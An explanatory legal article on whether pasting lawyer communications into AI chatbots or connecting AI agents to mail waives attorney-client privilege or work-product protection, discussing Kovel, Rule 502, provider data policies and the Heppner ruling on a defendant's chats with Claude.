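# Whether Sharing Confidential Matters with AI Assistants and Agents Waives Legal Privilege

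## What legal privilege protects and how it is lost

Legal privilege is the right to withhold certain confidential communications, especially those between a client and a lawyer, from an opponent in a lawsuit or from the government in a prosecution. People usually lose that right if they tell an outsider what they and their lawyer discussed. American courts have recently had to decide whether an AI system, or the company that runs it, counts as an outsider.

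Suppose a woman in a contract dispute gets an email from her lawyer saying that her position on one clause is weak and recommending a settlement. She does not understand the legal terms, so she copies the whole email into a chatbot and asks what it means, and the chatbot explains it in plain English. Months later the other side demands her chat history. It contains the prompt (the text a user gives an AI system), which is the lawyer's email and her question, and the output, which is the chatbot's answer. A court could well treat the email differently from the rest, and nearly all the law it would apply predates chatbots.

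### Attorney-client privilege

American judges developed legal privilege case by case, and federal courts still do under Article V of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Privileges (Rules 501-502)*. However, in a civil case where state law governs the claim, it also governs the privilege.

In a common statement of the test, from the federal appeals court that covers New York, privilege "attaches" to a communication that meets three conditions. It must be between a client and his or her lawyer, the client must intend to keep it confidential and in fact do so, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) applied this test in *United States v. Heppner* to a criminal defendant's chats with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer's email in the example plainly qualifies. The client's question to the chatbot probably fails the first condition, because no lawyer took part in that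 exchange. Courts make exceptions for some outsiders who are needed for the legal advice, such as an interpreter, but the client in the example brought in the chatbot on her own.

Courts read the privilege narrowly because it keeps evidence from them. As Rakoff noted, it is an exception to the principle that a court needs all relevant proof to reach a reliable result. The usual justification is that clients will tell their lawyers embarrassing facts only if nobody can force the lawyers to repeat them. That reasoning gives judges little reason to extend the privilege to conversations that don't include a lawyer. The privilege also covers only the communication, not the underlying facts. A client cannot refuse to testify about whether she signed a contract merely because she discussed it with her lawyer.

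### Work product

Lawyers preparing for trial write down a good deal that never goes to the client, such as interview notes and guesses about what the other side will argue. The Supreme Court gave this material its own protection in a case that arose from the sinking of the tugboat *J.M. Taylor* on February 7, 1943, in which five of the nine crew members drowned. Three days later, the owners and their insurers hired a law firm. One of its lawyers, Fortenbaugh, took signed statements from the four survivors and made notes of what some other witnesses told him. A claimant for one of the dead men demanded copies of the written statements and the content of the oral ones. The owners and Fortenbaugh refused, and the trial court ordered them jailed for contempt until they complied.

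In *Hickman v. Taylor*, Justice Frank Murphy (1947) agreed with the claimant that attorney-client privilege did not cover the statements, since they came from witnesses and not from the client. The Court still refused his demand for the lawyer's file because he had shown no need for it. He could talk to the survivors himself and already had their testimony from a public hearing. If opponents could have such files for the asking, Murphy wrote, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten." A party with a real need could obtain them, for instance if a witness had died or was hard to reach, but Murphy thought hardly any need would justify disclosing the lawyer's own recollections of what witnesses had told him. Opponents could still ask about the facts themselves.

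A 1970 amendment added a version of this doctrine to what is now Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, *Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and answers from the other. Under Rule 26(b)(3), a party ordinarily cannot obtain documents prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative," a term that includes consultants, insurers and agents as well as lawyers. The opponent can overcome this protection by showing that it has a substantial need for the document and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the court must protect from disclosure the mental impressions, opinions and legal theories of the party's "attorney or other representative," which lawyers call opinion work product. The rule does not protect documents that a business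 would have created anyway.

On their face, the words "by or for" cover a person who prepares a case alone with a chatbot. The drafters' committee note records that courts had split over whether *Hickman* protected only lawyers' work, and that the new text would also cover what a party prepared. Some judges still read the rule more narrowly. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Court Refreshingly Interprets the Work Product Rule as it is Written*, praises an Oregon federal court for holding in 2015 that a plaintiff's friend could create work product, and calls it a mystery that other federal courts insist on a lawyer's involvement. Rakoff sided with the stricter courts, reasoning that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, but his was a criminal case, which the civil rule does not govern.

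The wording of Rule 26(b)(3) better supports the broad reading. The strict reading has some support in *Hickman*, where every reason Justice Murphy gave concerned lawyers. The rule also leaves a gap for people who act without a lawyer, because its extra protection for mental impressions covers those of attorneys and "other" representatives but doesn't mention the party's own.

### Two ways of losing protection

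Waiver is the loss of an existing protection, usually because the holder voluntarily disclosed the material. Most of the AI rulings depend on the differences between the two protections' waiver rules.

Attorney-client privilege depends on confidentiality, so disclosure to almost any third party can waive it. If a client forwards her lawyer's email to a friend, she has probably lost the privilege in it, even if the friend tells no one. Work-product protection is harder to lose. According to the treatise chapter *The Work-Product Doctrine*, a party generally waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes an adversary more likely to obtain it. Because the protection exists to keep trial preparation from the other side, the client could show her trial notes to the same friend without losing it, as long as the friend is discreet.

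Lawyers describe the threshold differently. The treatise requires only that disclosure became more likely. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege*, a law firm's commentary from March 2026, requires the likelihood to have risen "materially," and Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* requires it to have risen substantially. The difference could matter with a chatbot. An AI company that reserves the right to hand over data in litigation makes disclosure to an adversary slightly more likely than if the material had stayed private. It is much harder to argue that disclosure becomes substantially more likely when the company has no interest in the contract dispute at issue and the chat is one of many millions it holds.

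In the example, the client's lawyer wrote the email about a live dispute, so it may be work product as well as a privileged communication. If a court found that the client had waived the privilege by pasting the email, she could still argue that the work product protection survived.

### Attachment, waiver and the duty of confidentiality

Whether protection attached, whether someone waived it, and whether a professional breached a duty of confidentiality are separate questions, but discussions of AI and privilege often conflate them.

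Whether privilege attaches depends on the circumstances when the communication is made. If the client's question to the chatbot was never privileged, she had nothing to waive, and the provider's privacy terms may not matter. Sending the chat to her lawyer afterwards doesn't help, because an unprivileged document doesn't become privileged when a client gives it to a lawyer. Sidley makes a related point about companies that buy secure AI systems. Confidentiality is only one condition of the privilege, and an employee who discusses legal theories with a confidential system may still not meet the others.

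Waiver concerns whether something already protected, such as the lawyer's email in the example, has lost its protection. Whether privilege attached and whether it was waived can both come up in the same chat. Rakoff held that the defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged when they took place, and added in a footnote that if he had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege in that information by sharing it. A failure of privilege to attach exposes the chat, but waiver is in one respect worse for a client because it exposes advice that was protected until then and can extend to related advice.

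The duty of confidentiality is an ethical obligation on the professional. It covers more than privilege does, including most of what a lawyer learns about a client from any source, and the usual sanctions for breaching it are professional discipline or a lawsuit by the client. A lawyer who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot may breach this duty even if no court ever finds a waiver. The woman in the example has no such duty to anyone, so she can lose her privilege without having done anything wrong.

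### How far a waiver spreads

Disclosing one privileged email can also waive privilege over others on the same subject, which lawyers call subject-matter waiver. Under the traditional rule, as Emery describes it in *The Death of Selective Waiver*, a waiver to one adversary was generally a waiver to all adversaries on that subject. Litigants with millions of electronic documents complained about the enormous cost of checking every page, which they did for fear that one mistaken disclosure would waive privilege over the whole file. The U.S. Congress responded by enacting Federal Rule of Evidence 502 in *Public Law 110–322* (2008).

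Under Rule 502(a), subject-matter waiver applies only if the party waived intentionally, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together. In its explanatory note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 502* (2012), the advisory committee described subject-matter waiver as aimed at a party who puts protected material into the case selectively and misleadingly. An accidental disclosure therefore never leads to subject-matter waiver.

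Under Rule 502(b), a party who inadvertently hands over a protected document keeps the protection if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. Correcting it usually means notifying the recipient, who under Rule 26(b)(5)(B) must return, sequester or destroy the document and may not use it until the court has ruled. The committee added in 2007 that a party who screens documents with "advanced analytical software applications" may, depending on the facts, have taken reasonable steps.

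Rule 502(d) is the strongest provision. It lets a federal court order that disclosure connected with the case before it is not a waiver, and that order binds everyone in all other federal and state proceedings. The order can apply even if the disclosing party was careless. A private agreement between the parties binds only those who signed it unless the court puts it into an order. Security Boulevard recommends 502(d) orders written specifically for document review with AI.

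Rule 502 gives limited help to the client who used the chatbot. The limits on waiver in 502(a) and 502(b) apply to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal agency, and 502(c) covers disclosures in state proceedings, but she disclosed the email at home, outside any proceeding. An order under 502(d) must concern disclosure connected with pending litigation, and she may have pasted the email before anyone sued. The older judge-made law of waiver therefore still governs her disclosure, including how far the waiver extends. The committee also said explicitly that the rule does not address whether protection attached in the first place, so no order under it can make an unprivileged chat privileged. The rule covers only attorney-client privilege and work product, not the privileges for doctors and therapists.

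### What happens to a prompt

To decide whether the client disclosed her lawyer's email to anyone, a court needs to know where the text went. When she presses enter, her device sends it over an encrypted connection to computers that the AI provider owns or rents. The system there decrypts the text, runs it through the model and sends back the answer. Consumer and enterprise tools both work this way. People use consumer tools under the provider's standard public terms, while organizations use enterprise tools under a contract that typically bars training on their data and imposes confidentiality. A locally run model works on the user's own computer or the law firm's own servers, so no provider receives the text.

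Sending confidential text through another company's servers probably does not waive privilege by itself. Email passes through other companies' servers too, and some ethics opinions once warned lawyers against using it for that reason, according to Security Boulevard. Courts settled on the rule that privilege survives if the lawyer takes reasonable precautions, and they later took much the same approach to cloud storage. Any argument that chatbots are different therefore has to rest on what the provider may do with the text after receiving it.

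Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers its consumer tools, the company can keep chats until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them within 30 days, unless it needs them longer for legal, security or fraud reasons. A court can also order a provider to keep data it would normally delete, as one did with OpenAI in 2025. Enterprise customers can get shorter retention periods. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep prompts or outputs after processing a request, except for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

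An AI provider's promises about data retention can vary by model. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had required business customers to accept 30 days' data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic has since made some customers eligible to use Fable with zero retention. Its data policies for these models, which it calls "Covered Models," also apply when a customer uses them through another company's cloud. A law firm that wants to prove confidentiality will need the terms that applied to that model on the day of the chat, not just an invoice for an enterprise plan.

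OpenAI may use consumer chats to train its models unless the user opts out. Anthropic (2025) asks consumers to choose, and keeps the data for five years if they agree. Enterprise contracts usually rule out training unless the customer opts in. For privilege, the provider's permission to use the text probably matters more than the chance that a later model will repeat a lawyer's email to a stranger. A provider that may use the text for its own purposes looks more like a recipient than a carrier such as a telephone company. Opting out removes that argument, but the provider still has the stored copy.

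OpenAI's consumer policy allows it to monitor content for misuse and to disclose personal data to its vendors. Under its zero-retention arrangement, OpenAI's staff cannot review customers' content, except for flagged images. The administrators of a business account can also read what its users type. An employee who asks her company's chatbot about her claim against the company may therefore be showing the question to her opponent, which would endanger even work-product protection.

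**Legal process.** In its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American authorities the content of chats, and a subpoena or court order for other user data. It makes an exception for emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury, and it normally notifies the user before disclosing. Its consumer privacy policy reserves broader rights, including disclosure to protect the company against legal liability. A provider that has kept no data has little to disclose, but an opponent in a civil case can usually demand the chats directly from the user, who has them in her account. An opponent can also demand transcripts of chats with a local model. If neither privilege nor work product covers a transcript, storing it only on a laptop will not keep it out of discovery.

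### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent can open files, use accounts and take actions for its user, while a chatbot only answers. The client in the example chose which email to paste, but if she connects an agent to her mailbox and asks it to sort out her contract problem, it may pull in every message from her lawyer, including some she has forgotten. OpenAI's consumer policy classes data from connected services, like typed prompts, as content that the company collects. A court would have to decide whether she voluntarily disclosed messages she never selected, and the answer might depend on how much access she knowingly gave.

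An agent that runs a web search, fills in a form or writes to a supplier also passes text to other companies, and OpenAI warns that information its users share with such partners falls under the partners' own terms. A locally run agent loses much of its advantage as soon as it does this. Long tasks also give providers a reason to keep records because, as OpenAI explains, some kinds of misuse show up only across many interactions. The worst case for the client is an agent that emails her lawyer's assessment to the other party while negotiating, because disclosure to an adversary is the one kind that ordinarily waives work product protection as well as privilege.

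## United States v. Kovel: interpreters, accountants and other necessary agents

Lawyers use the term "necessary agents" for interpreters and other outsiders whose help is needed to give legal advice. The leading American case on them, United States v. Kovel, arose from a tax investigation in New York in 1961. Anyone who argues that a client or lawyer can show confidences to an AI tool without losing the privilege has to start with Kovel.

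### The accountant and the grand jury

Kovel, a former Internal Revenue agent, had worked since 1943 for a law firm that specialized in tax. In September 1961 a federal grand jury investigating Hopps, one of the firm's clients, called Kovel to testify. Kovel admitted receiving a statement of Hopps's assets and liabilities but refused to tell the jurors what it was for, claiming attorney-client privilege. The government was in a hurry because it feared the time limit for bringing charges would expire within days. The trial judge told the prosecutor not to bother citing authority, told Kovel "I'm not going to listen," and sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt.

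In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected both sides' arguments about privilege. Kovel had argued that anything a client told a law firm's employee was automatically privileged, and the government had argued that nothing a client told an accountant ever could be. Judge Henry Friendly wrote that lawyers cannot create privilege just by putting accountants or investigators on the payroll when those people are "operating under their own steam." But few lawyers could practice without secretaries, file clerks and messengers. The government conceded that the privilege covered staff with "menial or ministerial" duties, and Friendly saw no reason to limit it to them.

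Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter and thought the privilege should cover four situations. In the first, a lawyer sends a client who speaks a foreign language to an interpreter for a literal translation. In the second, a lawyer who knows a little of the language keeps a more fluent employee in the room to help. In the third, the client brings someone along to give that help. In the fourth, the lawyer sends the client to a nonlawyer who speaks the language, interviews the client and writes his own summary, "perhaps drawing on his own knowledge in the process."

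Judge Friendly wrote that accounting is a foreign language to some lawyers nearly all the time and to nearly all lawyers some of the time. An accountant's presence therefore does not destroy the privilege if it is "necessary, or at least highly useful, for the effective consultation" between client and lawyer, whichever of them hired the accountant. The privilege can also cover a client who first tells his story to an accountant without the lawyer present, as long as the lawyer engaged the accountant to interpret it for him.

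The privilege applies only if the client is speaking in confidence to get legal advice from the lawyer. If he wants only accounting services, or "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's," there is no privilege. A client who goes to his own accountant first gets no protection for that conversation, even if he later takes the same problem to a lawyer. If he brings the same accountant along to the lawyer's office, he may be protected. Friendly conceded that this line might look rather arbitrary and would be harder to apply than the rule either side wanted.

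The court never decided whether Hopps's communications were privileged. Nobody had established why Hopps was dealing with Kovel rather than one of the firm's lawyers, so Friendly vacated the sentence and sent the case back for the trial judge to find out. He also faulted Kovel's lawyers for not offering evidence on the point. Later privilege claims have often failed for the same lack of evidence.

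### How later courts narrowed the rule

Monroe Adlman, a lawyer and the vice president for taxes at Sequa Corporation, asked the company's auditors, Arthur Andersen, for a memorandum on the tax effects of a planned restructuring. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded the drafts. In *United States v. Adlman* (1995), Judge Pierre Leval accepted for the Second Circuit that *Kovel* could in principle protect such a document. But the trial court had found that Adlman failed to prove he wanted the memorandum to help him give legal advice, and the panel saw no clear error in that finding. A short letter written at the time, stating what the accountants would do and for whom, might have changed the result. The panel sent the separate question of work-product protection back to the trial court, as Buch reports in *Adlman court holds work-product doctrine is inapplicable to pretransaction memoranda*.

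Four years later, in *United States v. Ackert*, Leval (1999) took a stricter view. In 1989 the investment bank Goldman Sachs had proposed a deal to Paramount that would cut Paramount's taxes. Paramount's tax counsel, Eugene Meyers, spoke several more times with one of the bankers, David Ackert, to learn how the deal would work. When the IRS wanted to question Ackert about those conversations, Paramount claimed privilege. Leval assumed that the conversations had helped Meyers advise Paramount but still ruled against the company. He wrote that the privilege protects communications between client and lawyer, "not communications that prove important to an attorney's legal advice." Meyers had gone to Ackert for facts that Paramount did not have, rather than for help understanding what Paramount had told him.

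The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, considered what "necessary" means in a tax dispute over a family business. William and Patricia Cavallaro owned a toolmaking company, and their sons owned a company that sold the toolmaker's glue-dispensing machines. The companies merged in 1995, and the merged company sold for about $97 million the next year. The IRS suspected that the family had overvalued the sons' company to disguise a gift, and it demanded records from Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that the sons' company had hired. The parents replied that the accountants had been assisting the parents' lawyers since December 1994.

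In *Cavallaro v. United States*, Judge Sandra Lynch (2002) found strong evidence that Ernst & Young had given accounting advice throughout, and no document from the time recorded a change in its role. She also doubted that the parents' lawyer, a trusts-and-estates specialist with over twenty years' experience, had needed the firm's help. Quoting a treatise, she required an outsider to be "nearly indispensable or serve some specialized purpose" in the communication between lawyer and client, and added that "[m]ere convenience is not sufficient." The accountants had checked the legal advice against the company's books, but that was not enough.

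An opponent seeking a client's chats will certainly quote that passage, but it is weaker authority than it looks. Lynch only assumed that the First Circuit would adopt *Kovel*, and she kept using Friendly's looser phrase, "highly useful," alongside the treatise's stricter one. The privilege claim over communications with Ernst & Young would have failed under either wording, because nobody had hired the firm to help the lawyers.

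The narrow reading of *Kovel* still has support. In August 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware called *Kovel* a "limited extension" of the privilege in *Dunn v. Patriarch Partners, LLC*. Commenting on that ruling, McGuireWoods (2025) took a stricter view of a client's own helpers, writing that the privilege covers only those the client needs in order to communicate with the lawyer, usually just translators or interpreters. Friendly's opinion in *Kovel* was broader, since he was willing to protect a conversation attended by an accountant the client had hired.

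### Publicists, consultants and the functional equivalent of an employee

Other courts have stretched the exception. In *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas Dated March 24, 2003*, a public relations firm was working with the lawyers of a woman who faced possible indictment. Judge Lewis Kaplan (2003) of the federal trial court in Manhattan relied on *Kovel* and protected most of the communications between the firm and the lawyers, as New York Legal Ethics recounts in *Attorney-Client Privilege & Public Relations Firms*. This is a generous use of the interpreter analogy, because a publicist does not translate anything in the ordinary sense. In a trademark case in 2000, Judge Rakoff of the same court, who later decided *Heppner*, had refused to protect a public relations firm's communications because he thought the firm was giving ordinary publicity advice.

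A separate line of cases treats the outsider as part of the client instead of relying on the interpreter analogy. It began with Bieter, a partnership that two investors ran to develop farmland in Eagan, Minnesota. Bieter retained a consultant, Dennis Klohs, under a contract that expressly provided that he was not its agent, employee or partner. But Klohs worked from Bieter's office every day, represented it before the city council and often met its lawyers alone. When the project failed and Bieter sued its competitors, a magistrate ruled that showing documents to Klohs had destroyed any privilege in them.

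In *In re Bieter Company*, Judge Gerald Heaney (1994) overturned that ruling for the Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states. The Supreme Court had held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that a company's privilege can cover what its ordinary employees tell its lawyers, since they often have the facts the lawyers need. Heaney thought the same logic applied to an outsider with the same knowledge, and he called Klohs "the functional equivalent of an employee." The court then checked the conditions it applied to employees. Klohs had to be communicating to secure legal advice, at the direction of a superior who wanted that advice for the business, and about matters within his duties. The communications also had to stay among people who needed to know them. According to McGuireWoods, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, adopted the doctrine in *United States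 v. Graf* in 2010.

A company could try to use this doctrine for an AI agent that handles its correspondence and has more information from its files than any employee, but the argument looks weak. The agent formally meets several of the conditions, since it works at a superior's direction and within assigned duties. But Heaney and the Supreme Court wanted to encourage people with relevant knowledge to speak freely to lawyers, and fear of a subpoena does not affect what software discloses. The doctrine also concerns organizations, so it would not help an individual client.

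### Companies that only carry or store messages

An email provider is also an outsider, but a separate rule covers businesses that merely carry or store messages, so courts don't ask whether the provider helped the lawyer understand the client. New York put this rule into section 4548 of its Civil Practice Law and Rules. Under that section, a privileged communication does not lose its privilege solely because it was sent electronically, or because people "necessary for the delivery or facilitation" of the message may have access to its content.

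California's version, section 917 of the Evidence Code, also covers people involved in storage. It presumes that a client and lawyer communicated in confidence, and the opponent must prove otherwise. Section 952, which defines a confidential lawyer-client communication, allows disclosure to people who reasonably need the information to transmit it or to accomplish the purpose for which the client consulted the lawyer. The second category is much broader than carriers. In California it protects many of the disclosures that *Kovel* protects in federal court, and it may be the most promising text in either state for someone defending the use of an AI tool.

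The carrier rule makes sense because a client who emails her lawyer is not being careless with her secrets. The provider's staff could open the message, but she did not write it for them and has no reason to think they will read it. The same reasoning helps explain why bar ethics opinions came to accept email and cloud storage.

Because both statutes use the words "sole reason," however, a communication can still be unprivileged for other reasons. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co.* (2011), a California appeals court held that, despite section 917, an employee had no privilege in emails she sent to her lawyer from her employer's computer, because the employer had warned staff that it might monitor the system. The court compared this to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room in a loud voice with the door open. These statutes also do not bind a federal court applying federal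 privilege law. Friendly doubted that an older New York statute on lawyers' employees governed a federal grand jury, though he thought it only restated the common law.

Chatbots fit the carrier rule awkwardly. The New York and California provisions preserve an existing privilege between client and lawyer while their message is in transit or storage, but a client's question to a chatbot is not on its way to a lawyer. The rule fits better when a lawyer uploads a client's file to a secure AI workspace, since the provider then stores a document that is already privileged. The provider also processes the text, but so do email providers when they filter spam and index messages for search. The AI company could fall outside the rule if it has the right to have its staff read the text or to use it to train models.

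### Three ways of using an AI tool

No court appears to have squarely decided whether attorney-client privilege survives when a lawyer uses an enterprise AI tool, or when a client uses an AI tool because her lawyer told her to. Judge Rakoff suggested in *Heppner* that Claude might arguably have functioned like a lawyer's agent if the defendant's lawyers had directed him to use it. They had not, so the remark is not a holding. A federal court in California has protected lawyers' own prompts as work product, but that protection does not depend on *Kovel*. The analysis that follows is therefore a prediction based on the older cases.

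Suppose the lawyer in the contract dispute puts the client's emails into the firm's enterprise tool and asks for a chronology. The provider has promised confidentiality and may not use the text for its own purposes, so it is in much the same position as an outside copying service or a company that hosts documents for lawyers to review. Friendly's remarks about clerks and messengers would cover the provider without any comparison to interpreters, and a court could reach the same result under the carrier rule. The emails very likely stay privileged, and so does a chronology that would reveal their contents. But if the lawyer asks the tool what similar contracts usually cost, *Ackert* suggests that the exchange is not a privileged communication, and the lawyer would have to rely on work-product protection.

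Suppose the lawyer tells the client to use the firm's tool to review her records and produce a summary for their next meeting. This is close to Friendly's example of the nonlawyer who interviews the client and writes up his own account for the lawyer. The argument for privilege is good if the firm chose the tool, holds the account and gave its instructions in writing beforehand. The taxpayers in *Cavallaro* tried to reconstruct such an arrangement later and failed. The argument is weaker if the lawyer merely says "try asking a chatbot" and the client opens a consumer account, because the lawyer has not engaged anyone and no contract protects the client's confidences. Even under careful instructions, the client can go outside the privilege by asking the tool whether she should settle, because she is then seeking the tool's advice rather than the lawyer's.

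A client who pastes her lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot on her own initiative has the weakest claim to privilege. Her questions to the chatbot resemble the conversations with a client's own accountant that *Kovel* left unprotected. She has also given the privileged email to a company that her lawyer did not engage and that may have reserved the right to use it. The carrier statutes help her little, because she was not using the chatbot to send the email to anyone.

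A client who uses a chatbot only to draft a message to her lawyer, and then sends it, could still argue for privilege by combining a question left open in *Kovel* with a later holding. In a footnote, Judge Friendly declined to decide whether a client's communications with an accountant might be privileged if the accountant was acting as the client's agent in passing information to the lawyer. The Second Circuit held in *United States v. DeFonte* (2006) that a person's own notes of what she wants to discuss with her lawyer can be privileged if she then discusses them. The client would still have to show that she kept the draft confidential, which a consumer tool's terms make difficult.

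### Objections to treating an AI tool as a necessary agent

Many uses of chatbots resemble the banker's role in *Ackert*, because the chatbot supplies law, facts and opinions that neither the client nor the lawyer had. Adding knowledge does not by itself put every use in that category. One of Friendly's interpreters drew on his own knowledge and wrote his own summary, and every accountant has learning that the client lacks. Leval was concerned with where the information came from. A tool that explains the client's ledgers to her lawyer is working on what the client has communicated, whereas one that reports how local juries tend to rule is supplying new information. A court that followed *Ackert* closely would have to sort prompts individually, and a single chat could easily contain both kinds.

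The objection that an AI tool is merely convenient is a bigger problem for clients than for lawyers. A client who can read English and telephone her lawyer does not need a chatbot to consult him, even if it saves her a lot of time and money. She probably loses under Lynch's wording in *Cavallaro*. She has a better case under the "highly useful" standard, especially if a disability or poor English makes legal letters hard for her to follow, because the tool is then doing an interpreter's job. Lawyers can answer that nobody applies this test to their office staff. A lawyer who dictates a letter to a secretary does not waive privilege, even though he could have typed it himself. If courts treat an enterprise tool like the equipment and staff of an ordinary law office, they may never consider whether it was necessary. If they treat it like an outside expert, a lawyer with a million documents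 to review could probably show necessity, but one who wanted a two-page letter summarized would struggle.

*Kovel* does not require a helper to hold a license, which weakens the objection that an AI tool owes nobody any duties, has no license to lose and cannot promise to keep a secret. Judge Friendly was ready to protect a conversation interpreted by an unlicensed friend of the client, unless the circumstances showed that it was not confidential. For most helpers, the safeguard is the lawyer's supervision or a contract.

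The complaint also conflates the software with the company that provides it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, incapable of being an agent. On that view, a chatbot, like a word processor, can be neither a necessary agent nor an eavesdropper. The only possible outsider is the provider, which can bind itself to secrecy, as enterprise providers typically do. The complaint is strongest when a consumer provider reserves the right to train on chats, or to disclose them to protect itself, because it has then promised much less secrecy.

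## United States v. Heppner: a defendant's chats with Claude

Bradley Heppner, a Dallas executive, used the chatbot Claude to plan his defense while federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. On February 10, 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled that the prosecutors could read the resulting documents. Rakoff knew of no earlier American case on whether attorney-client privilege or work-product protection covers a person's exchanges with a public AI service about a pending criminal investigation. He held that neither protection had ever applied to the documents, and he discussed waiver only in a footnote.

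### How Heppner made the documents

Heppner chaired GWG Holdings, a listed company that raised money by selling bonds, mostly to retail investors and retirees, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Public Company CEO And Chairman Convicted Of Fraud* (2026). GWG went bankrupt in 2022. A grand jury indicted Heppner on October 28, 2025, alleging that he had defrauded GWG's investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents arrested him the following week, they searched his home under a warrant and took documents and electronic devices. His lawyers later told the prosecutors that the seized material included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

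Heppner created the documents in 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and discussions with the government had made clear he was the target. They outlined a defense strategy and the factual and legal arguments he might make against the charges he expected. His lawyers said that he had typed in some information they had given him, that he had created the documents to talk to them and get legal advice, and that he later shared the contents with them. The prosecutors agreed to set the documents aside without reading them until the judge ruled.

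The lawyers also conceded that they had not told Heppner to use Claude, and that the documents, though they later affected the lawyers' strategy, did not reflect it when he created them. These concessions left the lawyers little to argue, and Rakoff relied on both in the 12-page memorandum he issued on February 17. The ruling is therefore weaker authority against a client whose lawyer told them to use an AI assistant, or whose chats set out the lawyer's own plan.

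### Why attorney-client privilege did not attach

Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three conditions for attorney-client privilege, and perhaps all three. The simplest failure was that Claude is not an attorney, and privilege does not protect a discussion of a legal problem between two nonlawyers. Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the claim.

Some commentators had urged courts to treat a chatbot as software, so that typing into Claude would be like typing into an online word processor and would not be a communication with anyone. Rakoff replied that using a word processor is not privileged in itself either and, citing the law professor Ira Robbins, that every recognized privilege depends on a trusting human relationship. The reply about word processors is correct but incomplete, because it does not address the commentators' point that a file may be privileged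 for some other reason, such as being a client's notes for a meeting with her lawyer, and that the choice of software should not change that.

On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on the privacy policy Anthropic adopted on February 19, 2025. As he read it, Anthropic collects what users type and what Claude returns, uses this data to train Claude, and may disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Anthropic may also disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena. Claude's users agree to this policy, so Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. He cited in support another judge's January 2026 order about ChatGPT logs.

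Rakoff wrote that the exchanges lacked confidentiality "not merely because" Heppner had communicated with a third-party platform but also because of Anthropic's terms. He did not say whether using an outside company's system would have been enough without those terms. A company that wants to distinguish its enterprise tool from Heppner's account has to argue that it would not have been.

Rakoff called the remaining condition, that the communication be for the purpose of getting legal advice, "perhaps" a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them. Rakoff thought this did not matter because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude. Rakoff pointed out that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. When prosecutors asked, it answered that it was not a lawyer and that the user should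 consult one.

This is the weakest step in the opinion. A client who writes down questions for her lawyer wants the lawyer's advice whether or not the lawyer told her to write them. The disclaimer came from the prosecutors' test of Claude, so it is poor evidence of what Heppner saw or wanted. If anything, a disclaimer advising users to consult an attorney makes it more believable that he was preparing to consult his. Rakoff did not need this step, since he had already found that the documents failed the other two conditions.

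### Sharing a document with a lawyer afterwards

Heppner's lawyers also argued that the documents were privileged because he had shared their contents with them. Rakoff rejected the argument, citing *Gould, Inc. v. Mitsui Mining & Smelting Co.*, a 1987 Second Circuit decision, for the rule that giving an unprivileged document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. Otherwise, anyone under investigation could keep incriminating records from investigators by sending them to a law firm.

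The rule covers only the document, so if Heppner sent his reports to his lawyers and asked what they thought, his question and their answer were privileged. The prosecutors did not need either, because the FBI had taken the reports from his home.

*Gould* does not settle whether a document was privileged from the start. Heppner could argue that his documents were notes for a discussion with his lawyers, the kind that *DeFonte* can protect. Rakoff distinguished *DeFonte* because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude. But the client in *DeFonte* had not shared the notes with a lawyer when writing them either, so Rakoff's answer to Heppner's best argument for privilege depends on his view of confidentiality.

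Rakoff could also have distinguished *DeFonte* on the ground that it protects the client's own account of what she means to tell her lawyer. Heppner's prompts might fit that description, but he did not write Claude's analysis of his defenses. He would have had to argue that he adopted it as his own message to counsel.

### The footnote on waiver

At the hearing, Heppner's lawyers suggested in passing that the documents contained information they had given him while representing him. The absence of a lawyer from the chat does not defeat this argument, because what a lawyer tells a client in confidence is already privileged and does not lose that privilege merely because the client writes it down again.

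In footnote 3, Rakoff wrote that Heppner had waived any privilege over information from his lawyers by sharing it "with Claude and Anthropic." He added that, given the privacy policy, Heppner had no reason to expect Anthropic to keep the information from others. In the footnote, Rakoff did not cite a case on waiver, identify which passages came from the lawyers, or say whether the waiver extended to their other advice on the same subjects.

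Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, and Kemp, in *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result*, argue that Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped once he found that no lawyer took part in the chats. They are right about most of the documents. But that finding alone would not have justified handing over any passages that repeated the lawyers' advice, and the defense could have asked to redact them. For those passages, Rakoff needed either the footnote or a finding that the lawyers had raised the point too casually for him to consider.

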